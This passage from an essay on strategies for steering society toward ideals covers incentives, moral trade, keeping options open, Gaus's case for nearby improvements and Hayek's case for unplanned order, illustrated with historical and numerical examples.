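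### Four ways to steer

People can pursue an ideal directly, as the smallpox campaign did. This works best when they can specify what they want and check whether they have achieved it. Larger ideals need more power. Carlsmith discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who fears that unrestrained competition will erode everything people value and wants to install a "Gardener" over the whole universe to prevent it. Alexander admits that central control risks another Stalin. Any description of the ideal will probably leave something out, and a ruler powerful enough to end all competition could ignore anyone who notices the mistake. In a world with many powers, other countries could at least try something different.

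It may be safer to change incentives so that competition rewards the ideal. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia, for children in poor countries. The promise gave manufacturers a reason to serve patients who couldn't have paid full price, and left the companies to work out how to make enough vaccine. Without a similar promise, patients who needed eflornithine had to wait for campaigners and a lucky coincidence.

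Competitors will pursue whatever the rules reward, even if it isn't what the rule makers intended. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, and people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A vaccine contract can specify doses and quality tests, but nobody knows how to write a similar contract for kindness. Someone also has to enforce the rules, and the richest competitors have the most to gain from rewriting them.

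People with different ideals can also bargain. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that two people can both do better by their own moral standards without either changing their mind. Suppose a vegetarian thinks her neighbour's meat-eating does 10 units of harm, and he would lose 3 units by giving it up. He thinks a donation from her to a malaria charity would do 8 units of good, and she would lose 4 by making it. If he gives up meat in return for the donation, she gains 10 − 4 = 6 by her own standards, and he gains 8 − 3 = 5 by his.

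Now suppose the neighbour doesn't much like meat, but says he will start eating it unless she pays him 4. Paying leaves her 6 better off than if he carries out the threat, but 4 worse off than if he had never made it. If threats like this succeed, people have a reason to make more of them, and to carry some out so that others take the rest seriously. The more someone cares about animals, the more a blackmailer can demand by threatening to hurt them. A law against such threats would have to distinguish them from honest offers. The difference depends on what the neighbour would otherwise have done, and he may be the only one who knows. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who put much of their hope for the future in bargaining, warn that threats could destroy much of what it achieves.

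A more cautious approach is to keep options open. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a state of society from which people could reach a very good future, even if they don't yet know what that future is. Such a society would avoid catastrophes, keep a variety of moral views alive and delay irreversible decisions to allow more time for thought. Similarly, a student who doesn't know what career she wants can get an education and stay out of debt. This strategy depends less than the others on the steerers having the right ideals, because it is based on the assumption that those ideals are partly wrong. People can still do plenty of good in the meantime, such as curing children of cancer, without closing off any future worth keeping.

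But somebody has to stop other people from closing off the options. Suppose that in each decade there is a 5% chance that some ruler locks in her own values. The chance that the future is still open after 200 years is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To lower the risk, a society would need institutions strong enough to defeat any such ruler, and those institutions might themselves be hard to remove. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. To choose those institutions, people would still have to decide whose ideals are good enough.

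### Nearby improvements

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus questions whether a distant ideal should guide reform. He pictures possible societies as a landscape in which more just societies are higher up. If the landscape is one smooth mountain, people can reach the top by always walking uphill, without knowing where it is. If it is rugged, walking uphill may leave them on a minor peak, and they can reach the highest one only by going down first. They then have to choose between a nearby improvement and the ideal.

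Gaus argues that people understand societies like their own much better than very different ones. Those who pursue the ideal therefore give up an improvement they can see for one they can hardly judge, and meanwhile somebody has to live through the descent. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the true gains from reforms of a given kind average zero, with a standard deviation of τ, and that people's estimates of those gains have errors with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow bell curves, then

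expected gain = estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose a nearby reform has an estimated gain of 5, with τ = 5 and σ = 2. Its expected gain is 5 × 25/29, or about 4.3. Suppose a distant ideal has an estimated gain of 40, with τ = 20 and σ = 60. Its expected gain is 40 × 400/4,000 = 4. The ideal's estimated gain is eight times the reform's, but its expected gain is slightly lower, even before counting the harm and expense of reaching it. This result depends on how uncertain the estimates are. If σ for the distant ideal were 30, its expected gain would be about 12.

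Small steps can also be a way of avoiding larger ones. In 1823 British campaigners founded a society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery, and the government asked the colonies to restrict whipping. Most planters resisted even that. The next year Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker, published *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition*, and within a decade much of the movement had adopted her position. Gaus's argument is weaker against her position than it may seem, because although a society without slaves was very different from Jamaica, the British knew a good deal about such societies from living in one. Planning a kind of society that nobody has ever seen is much riskier.

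### Leaving well alone

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to be wary of planning even where the goal is clear. His example in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) was tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. To do as well, a planner would have to know what each manufacturer knows about his own workshop, much of which nobody has written down. Better computers could help with the arithmetic, but someone would still have to supply the facts.

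Hayek later extended the argument to customs, which he thought could embody the experience of many generations. The preparation of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, is a good example. Women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, wash and boil it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitterness, and a family that skipped the other steps might notice nothing wrong for years, because the poisoning can build up slowly. A reformer who dropped those steps to spare the women work could do serious harm, and those who followed the custom might not be able to explain why the steps were needed.

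An unplanned order, such as a market, contains information only about the things that shaped it. In 1860, the price of an enslaved woman in New Orleans depended on the demand for cotton in Lancashire and the quality of new land in Texas, so it summed up more facts than any planner could have collected. But the price didn't reflect how much she wanted to be free, because she couldn't bid in the market.
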